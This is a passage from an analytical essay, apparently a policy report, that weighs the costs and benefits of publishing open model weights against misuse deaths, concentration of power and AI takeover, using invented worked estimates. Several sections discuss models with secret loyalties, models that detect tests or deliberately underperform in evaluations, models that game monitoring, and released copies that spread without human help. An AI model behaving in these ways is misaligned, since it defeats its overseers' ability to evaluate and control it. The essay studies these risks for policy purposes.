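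Open weights might even make this route easier. Forethought wants developers to train their models to follow the law and to write limits on use into government contracts. These measures depend on the developer keeping control of the model. A president whose suppliers refuse to build an obedient system could have officials retrain a published model instead. Davidson similarly suggested that companies could sell authoritarian countries AI with safeguards against leaders using it to cement their power, though he thought this might only delay the problem until China sold them an alternative. Countries that can download a model and remove its safeguards don't have to wait for that alternative.

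An accident could also concentrate power. More than 60% of Brandt and Segal's respondents said a serious accident affecting national security or public safety would leave frontier AI in fewer hands. More than 65% thought a major open-source frontier release, or a group of Global South countries pooling their computing power, would spread it more widely. A release that led to a serious attack could therefore first spread the technology and then prompt governments to take control of it.

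Governments may also intervene before any accident. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The question covered closed as well as open systems, so it does not measure the chance of a ban on open weights. But a government that blocks a hosted model as too dangerous is unlikely to let anyone download its weights, and the models that could balance a leading company's power are among the most likely to be blocked.

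### Amodei's main fear

In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei says his greatest worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He names China's government as the most capable threat of this kind. He considers it "irrelevant" whether such a state publishes its models' weights, since the most dangerous model might be trained in secret for the army and the security services.

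He prefers to limit what such a state can build. He would stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. He would also act against large-scale *distillation*, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation needs much less computing power than training from scratch, and he says it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones.

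Amodei is right that a state gains no military advantage over others by publishing its own model, and that a ban on publication would not stop it from keeping a better one. He is also right that, for the same reason, banning American companies from using Chinese models would do nothing about his main fear. But his argument covers only the models that the authoritarian state builds itself. If an American developer published the weights of the world's best model, China's government would get the full model without having to distil it. In that case openness would matter a great deal to his main fear, and would count against release.

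Chip controls have a drawback for people who fear American companies or an American president more than they fear China. Controls that work would leave the United States with a larger lead and make it harder for anyone outside the country to counter the power of its AI developers. Neither of the two nightmare scenarios in Amodei's statement is a seizure of power within the United States, and Anthropic would be one of the companies in a position to attempt one. A supporter of open weights could accept everything he says about China and still want Chinese weights to remain available as a check on American power.

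### A worked estimate

If p is 10% and open weights remove a fiftieth of it, c is 0.2 percentage points. The table shows one way to get that result, by dividing the 10% among the three routes. All the figures are invented.

| Route | Chance with closed models | Share that open weights remove | Points removed | Points removed if other remedies have halved the last two routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
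| AI openly loyal to leaders | 5% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Exclusive access | 3% | 5% | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| Secret loyalties | 2% | 2.5% | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| **Total** | **10%** | **2%** | **0.2** | **0.1** |

In the earlier example, release added 200,000 expected deaths from misuse. If lasting concentration of power is as bad as 1 billion deaths, release had to cut the chance of it by 0.02 percentage points to offset them. A cut of 0.2 points is ten times that. With Greenblatt's 100,000 deaths a year for four years, the required cut is 0.04 points, and 0.2 is five times as large. If lasting concentration is only as bad as 10 million deaths, the two cases require cuts of 2 and 4 points. Release falls far short of both, because it would have to remove at least a fifth of the entire risk.

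The result is fragile even at the higher valuation. If published models made openly loyal AI 4% more likely, by giving leaders a system they can retrain, the chance of that route would rise from 5% to 5.2%, which would cancel the whole gain of 0.2 percentage points. On the figures used earlier, the risk that an attack leads to lasting emergency rule would cancel 0.1 points, or half the gain.

The 0.2 points is also the effect of all open weights over the whole period of danger, so it has to be compared with all the misuse they cause. If that period lasts ten years and misuse causes 50,000 expected deaths a year, the total is 500,000 deaths and the required cut rises to 0.05 points. A single developer that publishes four months before a rival provides only a thirtieth of the protection, or about 0.007 points, against a required cut of about 0.0017. In both cases, the protection is about four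 times the required cut. But dividing the protection evenly over time overstates the protection from early releases, since a model published in 2026 would be of little help in a crisis in 2035.

| Chance of lasting concentration (p) | Open weights remove 1/500 | Open weights remove 1/50 | Open weights remove 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.002 points | 0.02 points | 0.1 points |
| 10% | 0.02 points | 0.2 points | 1 point |
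| 25% | 0.05 points | 0.5 points | 2.5 points |

The values in this table differ by a factor of more than a thousand, mostly because of r, the share that open weights remove. Forecasters have offered numbers that bear on p. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of r, though the argument for open release depends on it just as much. A survey could estimate r by repeating the Forecasting Research Institute's question about authoritarian economies under two scenarios, one where the best open model stays within six months of the frontier and one where developers stop publishing strong models.

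### Other ways to limit concentration

Open weights deserve credit only for protection that other measures would not provide. The coup report proposes three groups of measures, which are rules about how AI may behave, technical checks that enforce the rules, and steps that give more people the power to object. Davidson also told AXRP that just two separate developers would provide many of the benefits of competition. Each could check the other's models for secret loyalties, and one company's system could control a military robot and the other's could shut it down.

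| Measure | Route it mainly blocks | What open weights would add |
|---|---|---|
| Training AI to follow the law, and dividing command of military AI among many people | AI openly loyal to leaders | Nothing, and people can retrain a published model to break the rules |
| Audits with access to training data and code | Secret loyalties | Auditors whom the developer did not choose, and tests years later |
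| Sharing the best models with staff, auditors, legislators from all parties and foreign governments | Exclusive access | Access for everyone else, which nobody can withdraw |
| Buying military AI from several developers | Secret loyalties | Possibly one more supplier |
| Chip controls | An authoritarian state with the strongest AI | Nothing, and published weights give that state models it could not train |

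Shared access is the closest alternative to publication. Forethought recommends giving different groups access to different skills. The public should usually get skill in strategy, while hacking ability should go first to those who protect critical systems. Several government bodies should oversee military research, and the most powerful AI research tools should go to a developer's staff and its auditors. Publishing an ordinary model releases all these skills together. If training that isolates dangerous knowledge in removable modules worked at full scale, a developer could publish a model that is good at strategy and withhold its knowledge of weapons.

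Many of these measures barely increase the risk of misuse. A developer that wants to prevent concentrated power can let outsiders audit its models, publish the rules the models follow and give legislators the same access as its executives, without making the weights available to terrorists. It should do this first and then ask whether releasing the weights would still provide enough extra protection to justify the added deaths. In the example, that extra protection is 0.1 points instead of 0.2.

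Supporters of open weights can reply that the comparison should use the measures people will actually adopt. As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working to reduce this risk and one public grant programme, worth $4 million. If there is a 30% chance that governments and developers adopt the other measures, the expected benefit of open weights is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.17 points, which is closer to the 0.2 points expected without those measures than to the 0.1 expected with them.

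They can also point out that a leader can undo most of the alternatives. A president can dismiss auditors, change procurement rules and stop sharing models with the opposition, but cannot collect every copy of a published model. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards it proposes, but replies that some cannot be removed without the consent of others, such as a contract that limits what the government may do with a company's AI. It also expects that many would-be usurpers would try to seize power only if they had an easy chance.

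Copies of model weights that nobody can recall are most valuable in a country where the other safeguards have already failed. But a government that has dismissed the auditors can also seize data centres and restrict chip sales. People there could still run small models at home, and larger ones if they could reach computers abroad. The remaining protection would come mostly from copies in other countries, whose governments could use them to resist pressure from that government.

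## Loss of control as a third term

A ruler who uses AI to seize power needs the AI to obey. If it doesn't, the ruler loses power along with everyone else. Researchers disagree about whether publishing weights raises or lowers the chance of this loss of control, the term *a* in the break-even inequality. Outsiders with the weights can study how models go wrong, which should lower the risk. But publishing weights can also spread research advances, speed up the race between developers, and leave *misaligned* systems (ones that pursue goals nobody intended) on machines that nobody can switch off.

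### Greenblatt's trade-off

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, Greenblatt considers models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He argues in six steps:

1. Most deaths from AI will come from later systems that can do all human mental work, so a small effect on that later danger can outweigh a large effect today.
2. The chance of an AI takeover is about 30%. Takeover and other causes together will kill perhaps 20% of humanity in expectation.
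3. Publishing weights lowers the later risk, because people outside AI companies can do more safety research and the public sees more clearly what AI can do.
4. Publishing also raises the risk in some ways, such as by helping outsiders build more capable systems, but by less.
5. Governments and AI companies are not on course to handle the later risk competently without this help.
6. The net reduction is therefore probably worth more than the roughly 100,000 lives a year that misuse would cost.

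Greenblatt admits he doesn't fully justify the conclusion, because it depends on hard questions about how much extra safety research and public awareness are worth. He also declines to campaign for release, since the loss of life would be large and the benefit is uncertain. He would consider it a "unilateral and aggressive action" for a company to publish such a model on its own authority.

A 20 percent chance of losing all 8.2 billion people amounts to 1.64 billion expected deaths. If a year of open release causes 100,000 deaths, it still saves lives on balance if it reduces that expected loss by more than about one part in 16,000.

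The break-even cut in risk is slightly larger if only takeover counts. Greenblatt has guessed elsewhere that a takeover would kill about half of all people in expectation. At a 30% chance of takeover, the expected loss is 15% of humanity, or 1.23 billion deaths, so the break-even cut is about one part in 12,000. In the inequality, A is then 4.1 billion, and a year of release has to lower the chance of takeover from 30% to about 29.9976% to break even. Four years of release would have to lower it by four times as much.

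If all safety research outside the companies lowers the chance of takeover by one percentage point, it saves 41 million lives in expectation. Open release would then offset a year of misuse deaths if it made that research 0.25% more effective. But if publishing weights raised the chance of takeover by 0.0024 percentage points, the expected deaths from a year of release would double to 200,000. Whether release is beneficial therefore depends on a judgment about which effects are larger.

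### What outside researchers gain

How much outsiders can learn about a model depends on their access to it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) sorts research questions by the access they require. Researchers using a closed model can run limited, noisy tests on the text it returns. Only some developers also supply the probabilities behind that text. With the weights, researchers can see the model's internal states, which is enough to evaluate and compare models and to answer many questions about how they work.

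Access to a model's internal states matters for loss of control because a misaligned model might behave well whenever it detects a test. Tse and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Researchers who can examine or retrain a model have more ways to expose hidden misalignment than those who can only ask it questions.

But safety researchers may make little use of the largest open models. In the discussion of Greenblatt's essay, one commenter found little evidence that they had used the weights of DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Researchers mostly used models with 8 billion or 32 billion parameters. The commenter concluded that publishing small models provides most of the research benefit, and that small models will become dangerous later than large ones. Another commenter replied that researchers do use 70-billion-parameter models and will use larger ones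 as tools improve, but still saw a "substantial chance" that further open models would make almost no difference.

The models that first cross a dangerous threshold are likely to be among the largest, and few university groups have the chips to run them. This is a serious problem for the third step of Greenblatt's argument, because a developer could publish a smaller model for researchers and withhold the large one. Releasing the large model would then be justified only if the extra research it made possible outweighed the extra deaths.

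It is harder to credit open weights with raising public awareness. People already learn what AI can do from hosted chatbots, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a closed developer. Open weights do let anyone demonstrate what a model can do without its refusals, which a company might prefer to keep quiet. But some of the awareness could come from attacks that release makes easier, and Greenblatt's figure already includes those attacks as a cost.

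He also suggests, more speculatively, that open models could slow AI progress by cutting the revenue of the largest companies, which would then have less to invest. That would give safety researchers more time.

### How release could raise the risk

A published model can reveal how its developer built it. Outsiders can read its architecture directly and may be able to infer something about the training data from its outputs. Greenblatt thinks it is bad to publish weights that reveal major advances unknown to other leading developers, although he adds that most AI companies leak so much that this rarely decides whether a release is bad. *Sometimes people say releasing model weights is bad* argues that earlier releases by Meta and others contained no particularly interesting insight, so they did not hasten *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that matches people across most mental work.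 That may have been true of those models, but it is little evidence about a release from a developer that has found something new.

In 2016 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open, partly because he expected that anyone with the model could become a frontier developer. He has since pointed out that people can use today's open models but cannot improve on them the way a frontier company can, because that takes huge amounts of computing. This limit holds only while research depends on people and chips that few groups have, and a model that could do much of the research itself would weaken it.

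Release may also affect the race between countries. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state hurrying to get ahead could lose control of its AI and endanger every other state. One commenter on Greenblatt's essay thinks that published weights would bring more states near the frontier. North Korea, for example, probably cannot train a frontier model but might be able to adapt one. A leading developer may also feel less able to pause for safety work. With a six-month lead it can spend two months on tests and stay ahead, but not if a published model lets its rivals catch up. But a company that expects free copies of its product within months has less to gain from racing. Nobody appears to have measured which effect is larger.

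The third danger is that a developer publishes a misaligned model by mistake. Another commenter describes how this could lead to extinction if a capable model deliberately underperforms in its developer's tests, the developer publishes it, and copies spread and maintain themselves without human help. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi writes that open-weight models "cannot have a kill switch" and that a bill in Congress that would require AI companies to build one covers only hosted models. Even the companies that signed the open letter supporting open weights, published by Microsoft (2026), concede that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

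*Some thoughts on open-source AI* argues that a rogue model spreading across the internet would gain little power that way, and that people should worry more about AI systems seizing power from inside influential institutions. That seems right for today's models. But companies and governments install open models too. Tse and colleagues warn that if many applications rest on a few open models, a flaw in one model spreads to every application built on it. They list the ability to game monitoring among such flaws, but treat the problem only as an accident risk. A model that can fool its monitors is also a loss-of-control risk when it is installed in thousands of organisations that may never update it.

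### What would change Greenblatt's mind

Several of Greenblatt's conditions concern loss of control. He would no longer accept the deaths from misuse if he expected people to handle later AI risks reasonably well, because release would then prevent much less harm. He thinks the benefits of open weights would also be "substantially lower" if safety researchers had better access to closed models. He expects open weights to become harmful once models can significantly speed up AI research, or survive and copy themselves without help.

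If people had basically solved misalignment, he might support publishing even highly capable models, depending on the danger from biological weapons. Solving it would remove safety research as a reason to publish today's models, but it would also remove the main reason to withhold much stronger ones.

### How likely is a takeover?

In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk estimated the chance that humanity would die out or permanently lose power before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%. The question covered all causes, and most of the guests already worked on such risks, so the result reflects the views of concerned specialists rather than experts in general. Of the 59, 43 wanted more effort to go into the risk of people using AI to seize power. On average, respondents slightly favoured less effort on takeover by misaligned AI.

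Other groups disagree much more. In an earlier forecasting tournament, experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at between about one in a million (5th percentile) and 37% (95th percentile), excluding seven people who answered zero.

Concern about losing control extends beyond AI safety groups. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, over half of respondents put the risk of a loss of control that could lead to catastrophe at or above the level they consider acceptable. This result doesn't measure how likely respondents think such a loss of control is, because someone who tolerates only a one-in-a-million risk could give that answer while thinking it very unlikely.

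The table shows how much a year of open release would have to reduce the risk of a takeover to offset 100,000 deaths from misuse, assuming a takeover would kill half of humanity.

| Chance of takeover | Expected deaths from takeover | Share of the risk that release must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.23 billion | 1 in 12,300 |
| 10% | 410 million | 1 in 4,100 |
| 1% | 41 million | 1 in 410 |
| 0.1% | 4.1 million | 1 in 41 |
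| 0.001% | 41,000 | Impossible |

For someone who puts the chance of takeover below about 1 in 41,000, reducing that risk cannot justify the misuse deaths, even if release removed the risk entirely. Release could still raise a very low risk, so for sceptics the loss-of-control term can count heavily against publication but only slightly in its favor.

In Greenblatt's calculation, a high risk of takeover is the reason to accept open weights. Without that risk, he would consider releasing these models harmful. A commenter with a technical background, by contrast, dismissed much AI safety work as self-serving, because it suits closed companies to say that open AI means doom, and compared it with governments' attempts to restrict encryption. On Greenblatt's calculation, someone who doubts the takeover risk but supports release has to argue that the misuse estimate is too high, or that open weights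 are worth releasing because they protect against concentrated power.

### Does the lag give enough warning?

Alexander thinks open models add little to the danger of AI takeover because the best closed models are about six months ahead. Nobody yet knows how to *align* AI, that is, to make it reliably pursue the goals people intend. If closed developers never learn how, their own models will become dangerous first. If they do learn, their aligned systems will have about six months to warn people about dangerous open models and prepare for them, and he expects defenders to keep the advantage after that.

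Six months is the middle of the published range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes an estimate of about a year, while the more recent measures of general ability described earlier give three to four months. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* favors a lag of one or two years, which it describes as the existing situation, so that the world can prepare before everyone has the technology. If open models seem likely to catch up, it recommends requiring developers to give people time to build a new model into their defences before publishing its weights. The current gap is already shorter than the lag it favors.

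If closed systems did research ten times as fast as people, a six-month warning period would give them a far larger technical advantage over open models. But governments would still need about as long to pass laws, and hospitals about as long to replace old equipment.

The bigger difficulty is Alexander's own account of politics, in which societies refuse to prepare for approaching disasters and then overreact to the first blow. He is willing to wait for that blow with misuse, but thinks waiting would be folly with takeover, because a clever AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. But during the six-month lag, the warning would have to come from closed developers or their AI systems before any open model had done visible harm, and he expects people to ignore that kind of warning. thezvi also doubts that governments will act until someone gets badly hurt, citing the reaction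 to the Hugging Face attack, though he expects smaller disasters caused by people to come first if progress is not too sudden.

Even an aligned AI with a good plan would have to deal with dangerous copies of released models on private computers. thezvi argues that the response would involve mass surveillance at best and dictatorship at worst, and that withholding the weights would therefore have left people freer.

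### How much vetted access could supply

Greenblatt says that outside safety researchers benefit from three things: freedom to fine-tune a model, a version that does not refuse requests, and access to its weights and internal states. A developer can provide much of this without publishing anything. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three kinds of access:

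- **Black-box access** lets evaluators send requests and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning.
- **Grey-box access** adds limited information from inside the model, such as the probabilities behind its outputs.
- **White-box access** lets evaluators examine the model's internal workings in full and fine-tune it.

Evaluators can use some grey-box and white-box tools through a controlled interface, without receiving the weights. The highest access level that Charnock and colleagues propose also includes comprehensive information about the model, which can cover its training data. An approved researcher could in principle learn more about a closed model than anyone can learn about most open-weight models.

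Outside evaluators currently get far less access than they need. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most outside evaluations have only black-box access. Charnock and colleagues note that the outside evaluators AISI and Apollo had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Secure computing environments that would let outsiders work on a model without copying it still need to become more efficient. Deeper access also carries some risk of a leak. thezvi warns against repeating the release of Meta's first Llama model, in which the company gave many people download links, assuming the weights would not spread.

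A developer that controls access can also reject a critic's application or withdraw an old model before others replicate a finding. For this reason, Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have lasting access to the same version, which a downloaded copy provides automatically. Their proposal covers dangerous-capability tests, which are easier to schedule and supervise than open-ended research by hundreds of academics.

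An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that each year of release would avert 320,000 expected takeover deaths (about 1 in 5,000 of Greenblatt's total) through research on the published models, but would add 200,000 by speeding up the race and putting out models that nobody can withdraw.

| Effect of a year of release | Without vetted access | If vetted access supplies half the research benefit |
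|---|---|---|
| Takeover deaths averted by research | 320,000 | 160,000 |
| Takeover deaths added | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Misuse deaths added | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| **Net result** | **20,000 lives saved** | **140,000 lives lost** |

If the research benefit is halved, release goes from reducing takeover risk overall to increasing it, and the verdict changes too. A closed developer that considers open weights too dangerous can therefore weaken the case for them by giving outside safety researchers deeper access to its own models. Offering them only a few days of black-box testing strengthens Greenblatt's argument for publishing weights.

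## Why irreversibility lowers the acceptable risk

A developer that withholds a model can still publish it later, but it cannot take back the weights once they are published. The break-even inequality does not account for this difference, because it compares only releasing the model with withholding it and omits the option of waiting to learn more.

Economists call the value of what a decision-maker learns from such a delay the *quasi-option value*. The OECD traces the idea to 1974 papers by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry. This value arises only when the outcome is uncertain, the step is irreversible and the delay brings new information. The classic case is wilderness land. An owner who leaves it alone can build on it later, but nobody can restore it to wilderness once it is built up.

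### How much lower the limit is

Suppose a developer believes a model has probability q of being dangerous. Publishing the weights brings a benefit V if the model is safe and a loss D if it is dangerous. A conclusive test would take a year, and waiting for it would reduce V by a fraction d.

- Publishing now is worth (1 − q)V − qD on average.
- Waiting is worth (1 − q)(1 − d)V, because the developer publishes only if the model proves safe.

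Publishing now is better if the benefit it brings forward, (1 − q)dV, is larger than the expected loss, qD. That is true when

**q < dV / (dV + D)**

With invented values of V = 100, D = 1,000 and d = 0.2, the limit is 20/1,020, or about 2%. If waiting were impossible, the developer would have to choose between publishing and withholding for good, and publishing would be better up to a risk of 100/1,100, or about 9%.

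A model with a 5% chance of being dangerous falls between the two limits. Publishing it now is worth 95 − 50 = 45, so a developer that only asked whether release does more good than harm would publish it, even though waiting is worth 76.

The gap between 2% and 9% comes entirely from irreversibility. Suppose the developer could recall every copy after a year, and a fifth of both the loss and the benefit fell in that first year. Publishing now would then risk a loss of 200 instead of 1,000, and the limit would go back up to 20/220, or 9%.

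The limit also depends on how much a year's delay costs:

| Share of the benefit lost by waiting a year | Publish now only if the chance of danger is below |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 4.8% |
| 100% | 9.1% |

The table is about what users would lose from a year's delay, and many of them will have switched to another model in the meantime. The developer may still feel that it would lose nearly everything, because models go out of date quickly.

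### What a test has to achieve

Real tests are rarely conclusive. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but cannot show it is safe. If a test detects only a share s of dangerous models, waiting averts only that share of the loss, and the limit becomes dV / (dV + sD). A model that passes the test may still be too risky to publish.

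| Share of dangerous models the test detects | Publish now | Wait, then publish if the model passes | Withhold for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Below 2.0% | Above 2.0% | Never |
| 80% | Below 2.4% | 2.4% to 29% | Above 29% |
| 50% | Below 3.8% | 3.8% to 14% | Above 14% |
| 20% | Below 9.1% | Never | Above 9.1% |

Waiting for a test is worthwhile only if s, the share of dangerous models the test detects, is larger than d, the share of the benefit lost to delay. If a year's delay loses a fifth of the benefit, the test has to detect more than a fifth of dangerous models. This is a modest requirement, and testing a version of the model deliberately retrained for harm, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss, makes it easier to meet.

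A test can also fail to clear models that are safe. Zhang reports that Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, and that the company expects clear answers to become harder to get. If a test clears only half of safe models and the developer withholds the rest, the limit for publishing now rises from 2% to 5.7%. If the test never clears any, waiting for it means withholding the model permanently, and the limit is again 9%.

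A year of hosted use may reveal more than a year of testing. OpenAI told a US agency consulting on open weights that there is "a limit to what we can learn in a lab" and that real-world use is a critical source of lessons. Hosted use won't reveal everything, though, because safeguards prevent developers from seeing some of what the model could do without them.

Waiting can also reduce the loss itself. *Thoughts on open source AI* proposes that a developer identify the new harms its model would make possible, disclose them, and publish the weights only once society can withstand them. This follows a practice in cryptography, where researchers who find a flaw tell the people affected and give them a fixed time to respond before publishing. Google allowed 90 days when it broke SHA-1, a widely used security function. The AI proposal sets no deadline, so a developer might have to wait a decade.

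In the example, the limit is 3.8% whether a year of better defences halves D or a test detects half of dangerous models. A developer can therefore have good reason to wait even if its tests don't show whether the model is dangerous. In biology, stricter screening of DNA orders is one defence that could reduce D.

Some danger appears only after release. A commenter on the proposal worries that better fine-tuning, or better software around a model, could suddenly make published weights much more capable. They put the chance of this at perhaps 1% to 5% and suggested that people might accept it. Waiting a year would reveal only jumps that happened within that year, so the 2% limit is too strict for this part of the risk.

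### Rivals, defenders and options nobody uses

If a rival is about to publish an equivalent model, the developer's decision matters less, but the 2% limit stays the same. The limit rises if the rival's model brings the danger without the benefit, for instance because hospitals refuse to use a Chinese model that a terrorist would still download. If there is a 50% chance that a rival releases such a model as soon as the developer decides to wait, the limit is 3.8%, and if the chance is 90%, the limit is 17%.

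Chinese developers may become less free to publish model weights. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes draft rules that would restrict exports of the most advanced models. The criteria include at least 2 trillion parameters, training that used 10²⁶ calculations, or a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. China's commerce ministry calls the controls limited in scope, and consultation on the draft ran until 15 November. If the final rules stop Chinese companies from publishing their strongest weights, an American developer would have more to gain from waiting to release its own.

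Delay can also hurt defenders, whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous. Call this harm L. The limit becomes (dV + L) / (dV + D), so an L of 10 raises it from 2% to 2.9%. Bringing it back to 9% would take an L of about 73. In Commey's model, when attackers and defenders both need time to put published weights to use, immediate release is better than a head start for selected defenders only if defenders in general are faster than sophisticated attackers.

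Withholding weights can also cause irreversible losses, above all a lasting concentration of power, and these belong in L too. Commey's baseline sets permanent losses from controlled access at zero, but the wider analysis varies them. Controlled access was the best policy in 25.8% of combinations in the quarter of the range where these losses were smallest, and in 12.7% in the quarter where they were largest. A one-year delay is unlikely to decide whether a small group gains permanent power, but a permanent ban might, so the argument from irreversibility supports a delay much better than a permanent ban.

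It also assumes that the developer will publish the model if it proves safe. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, cites a warning that a delay counts as an option only if there is a credible right to act later and a meaningful decision left to make. Meta did announce in August that it planned to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). But the leading American laboratories do not publish even their older models, partly because they fear that others would use them to train competitors, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. If there is only an even chance that the developer will ever publish a model that passes, the limit for the public is 5.7%, the same as for a test that clears only half of safe models.

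Commercial incentives do not solve this. In the economic model in *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), a company decides in each period whether to open its model irreversibly or keep it closed and decide again later. Staying closed earns fees, which depend on how good the best open alternative is. The company therefore has a reason to wait while its lead is large and to publish once open rivals catch up, whatever its tests show. The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, suggests a trade in which AI companies would get the antitrust exemption they want in order to cooperate on security, and would commit in return to publishing capable models on a predictable schedule once the models pass independent risk evaluations. This would make waiting a real option, provided the evaluators were free to fail a model.

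### Acting after the first small disaster

Scott Alexander agrees that open weights are probably unsustainable but opposes campaigning for a ban now. He expects people to act only after a disaster, so he argues in his Astral Codex Ten essay that an early campaign for a ban would fail and use up its supporters' political influence. He thinks they should use that influence only on dangers where waiting for a first small disaster would be too late.

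He puts AI takeover in that group, but not criminal misuse. If criminals use open models for hacking, they may do billions of dollars in damage before governments ban the models. He finds bioterrorism scarier but notes that the median death toll on Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups is zero. AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He expects governments to panic when an AI-assisted anthrax mailing kills two people instead of one, long before anyone can wipe out a town. Until then the public keeps the benefits of open weights, and he thinks supporters of open weights deserve a chance to prove him wrong.

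He thinks the strongest objection is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one between the twofold and thousandfold stages. He replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone should alarm governments.

The objection depends on how quickly open models improve. Suppose a noticeable AI-assisted attack happens once every two years on average. If open models take three years to get from the twofold stage to the thousandfold stage, there is a 78% chance of at least one warning on the way. If they take one year, the chance is 39%.

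Governments also need time to respond. Going from a twofold to a thousandfold increase in danger takes about nine doublings, or one every four months over three years. At that pace, if a ban takes effect a year after the first attack, models eight times as dangerous as the one used in that attack will already be in circulation. If all nine doublings happen in one year, the ban will come too late to prevent any of the increase. Zhang notes that governments recognise restrictions on open release as one of the strongest safeguards available, but have no clear procedure for imposing them.

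Anthrax is a misleading example because it does not spread from person to person, so the death toll depends on how much the attacker can make and deliver. With a contagious virus, the toll depends mostly on the virus. AI that doubles the number of people able to make such a virus doubles the chance of a pandemic, but a small pandemic would not necessarily come first as a warning. In Righetti's model, about four in five attacks with such a virus fail to start an epidemic. A failed attack could serve as the warning, but only if investigators recognised it as deliberate and discovered that AI had helped. That would be hard if the attacker had used a downloaded model at home.

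The first attack could also inspire others, a risk Greenblatt raises in *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*. The attack that persuades governments to act might also create more attackers, who would already have the models they need.

Harm from hacking is much more likely to grow gradually than harm from contagious viruses, because attacks are frequent and mostly small. Frequent releases help because each new model is only a little more dangerous than the last. A developer that withholds its models for two years and then publishes its latest one skips the intermediate steps. Alexander's case is therefore fairly strong for cyberattacks and weak for contagious viruses.

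His prediction of panic has had one partial test. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the US government reached a voluntary accord with AI companies and still planned to exempt open models from testing. That is weak evidence against him, because the agents belonged to a closed developer and nobody died.

*Beyond the Binary* warns that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be "a costly mistake." Governments can prepare now without banning anything. *Thoughts on open source AI* favors policies that take effect only if evidence of danger appears, since these have few downsides if the fears prove wrong. It predicts that this evidence will come from closed models of similar ability before open models become dangerous. A government could pass a law now that lets it suspend new releases after a specified test result or incident, which would shorten the year of delay in the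 example.

### Restricting early to set a precedent

Some people want to oppose open releases before they become dangerous. They argue that a norm against them is easier to establish while little money depends on breaking it, and that developers used to publishing everything will not stop once releases become dangerous. In an early campaign, the 2023 *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29)*, organisers called on Meta to stop publishing weights before it released more advanced models with more dangerous abilities. *Thoughts on open source AI* argues that publishing Llama 2, Meta's main open model at the time, was good for the world and for safety research.

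Greenblatt finds the argument unconvincing because campaigners would be starting big political fights over demands they only half believe in, for a doubtful win that would achieve little. Open weights are popular, so those fights would lose campaigners support. He also thinks large companies and governments are somewhat unlikely to want to publish the most dangerous models anyway, though he concedes that they might underestimate a model's danger or have a commercial reason to release it.

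In the earlier example, permanently blocking a safe model causes a loss of 100, and publishing a dangerous one later causes a loss of 1,000. Blocking the safe model to set a precedent is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of stopping the dangerous one by more than 10 percentage points. If developers would hold back the dangerous model four times out of five anyway, the precedent would have to change their decision in more than half of the remaining cases, which is a lot to expect from a protest. Delaying the safe model by a year causes a loss of only 20, so the precedent would need to add just over 2 points. A habit of testing before release is therefore much easier to justify as a precedent than a ban.

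Another commenter on Greenblatt's essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* wants some people to call open release a terrible idea in advance, so that others will trust them after something goes wrong. Greenblatt objects only to campaigning, not to such predictions, and Alexander also recommends stating an honest prediction and taking no action. But a warning earns credibility only if it is specific, and someone who called Llama 2 dangerous in 2023 will find it harder to be believed about a model that really is dangerous.

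## The capability levels at which the verdict reverses

The terms of the break-even inequality grow at different rates as models improve. Ordinary benefits rise gradually, while expected deaths from misuse can jump once a model can help a new group of attackers. Releasing weights may reduce the risk of losing control of AI now, because it helps outside safety researchers, but could increase that risk later by helping many more groups build dangerous systems. Sorting models into five capability levels shows where these changes could reverse the verdict.

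| Level | What a model can do | What matters most in the calculation | Who draws a line against release here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | Nothing that seriously helps anyone cause mass deaths | Ordinary benefits | Only campaigners who want an early precedent |
| Amateur weapons | Help people with basic training make known weapons | Misuse, weighed against concentrated power and loss of control | Hendrycks and colleagues |
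| Advanced weapons | Help experts create new weapons, or break into well-defended systems unaided | Misuse | Greenblatt, with some doubt |
| Faster research | Speed up AI research substantially, or survive and copy itself without help | Loss of control | Greenblatt |
| Automated research | Do all the work of a research laboratory | Loss of control and concentrated power | Greenblatt, unless people have solved misalignment |

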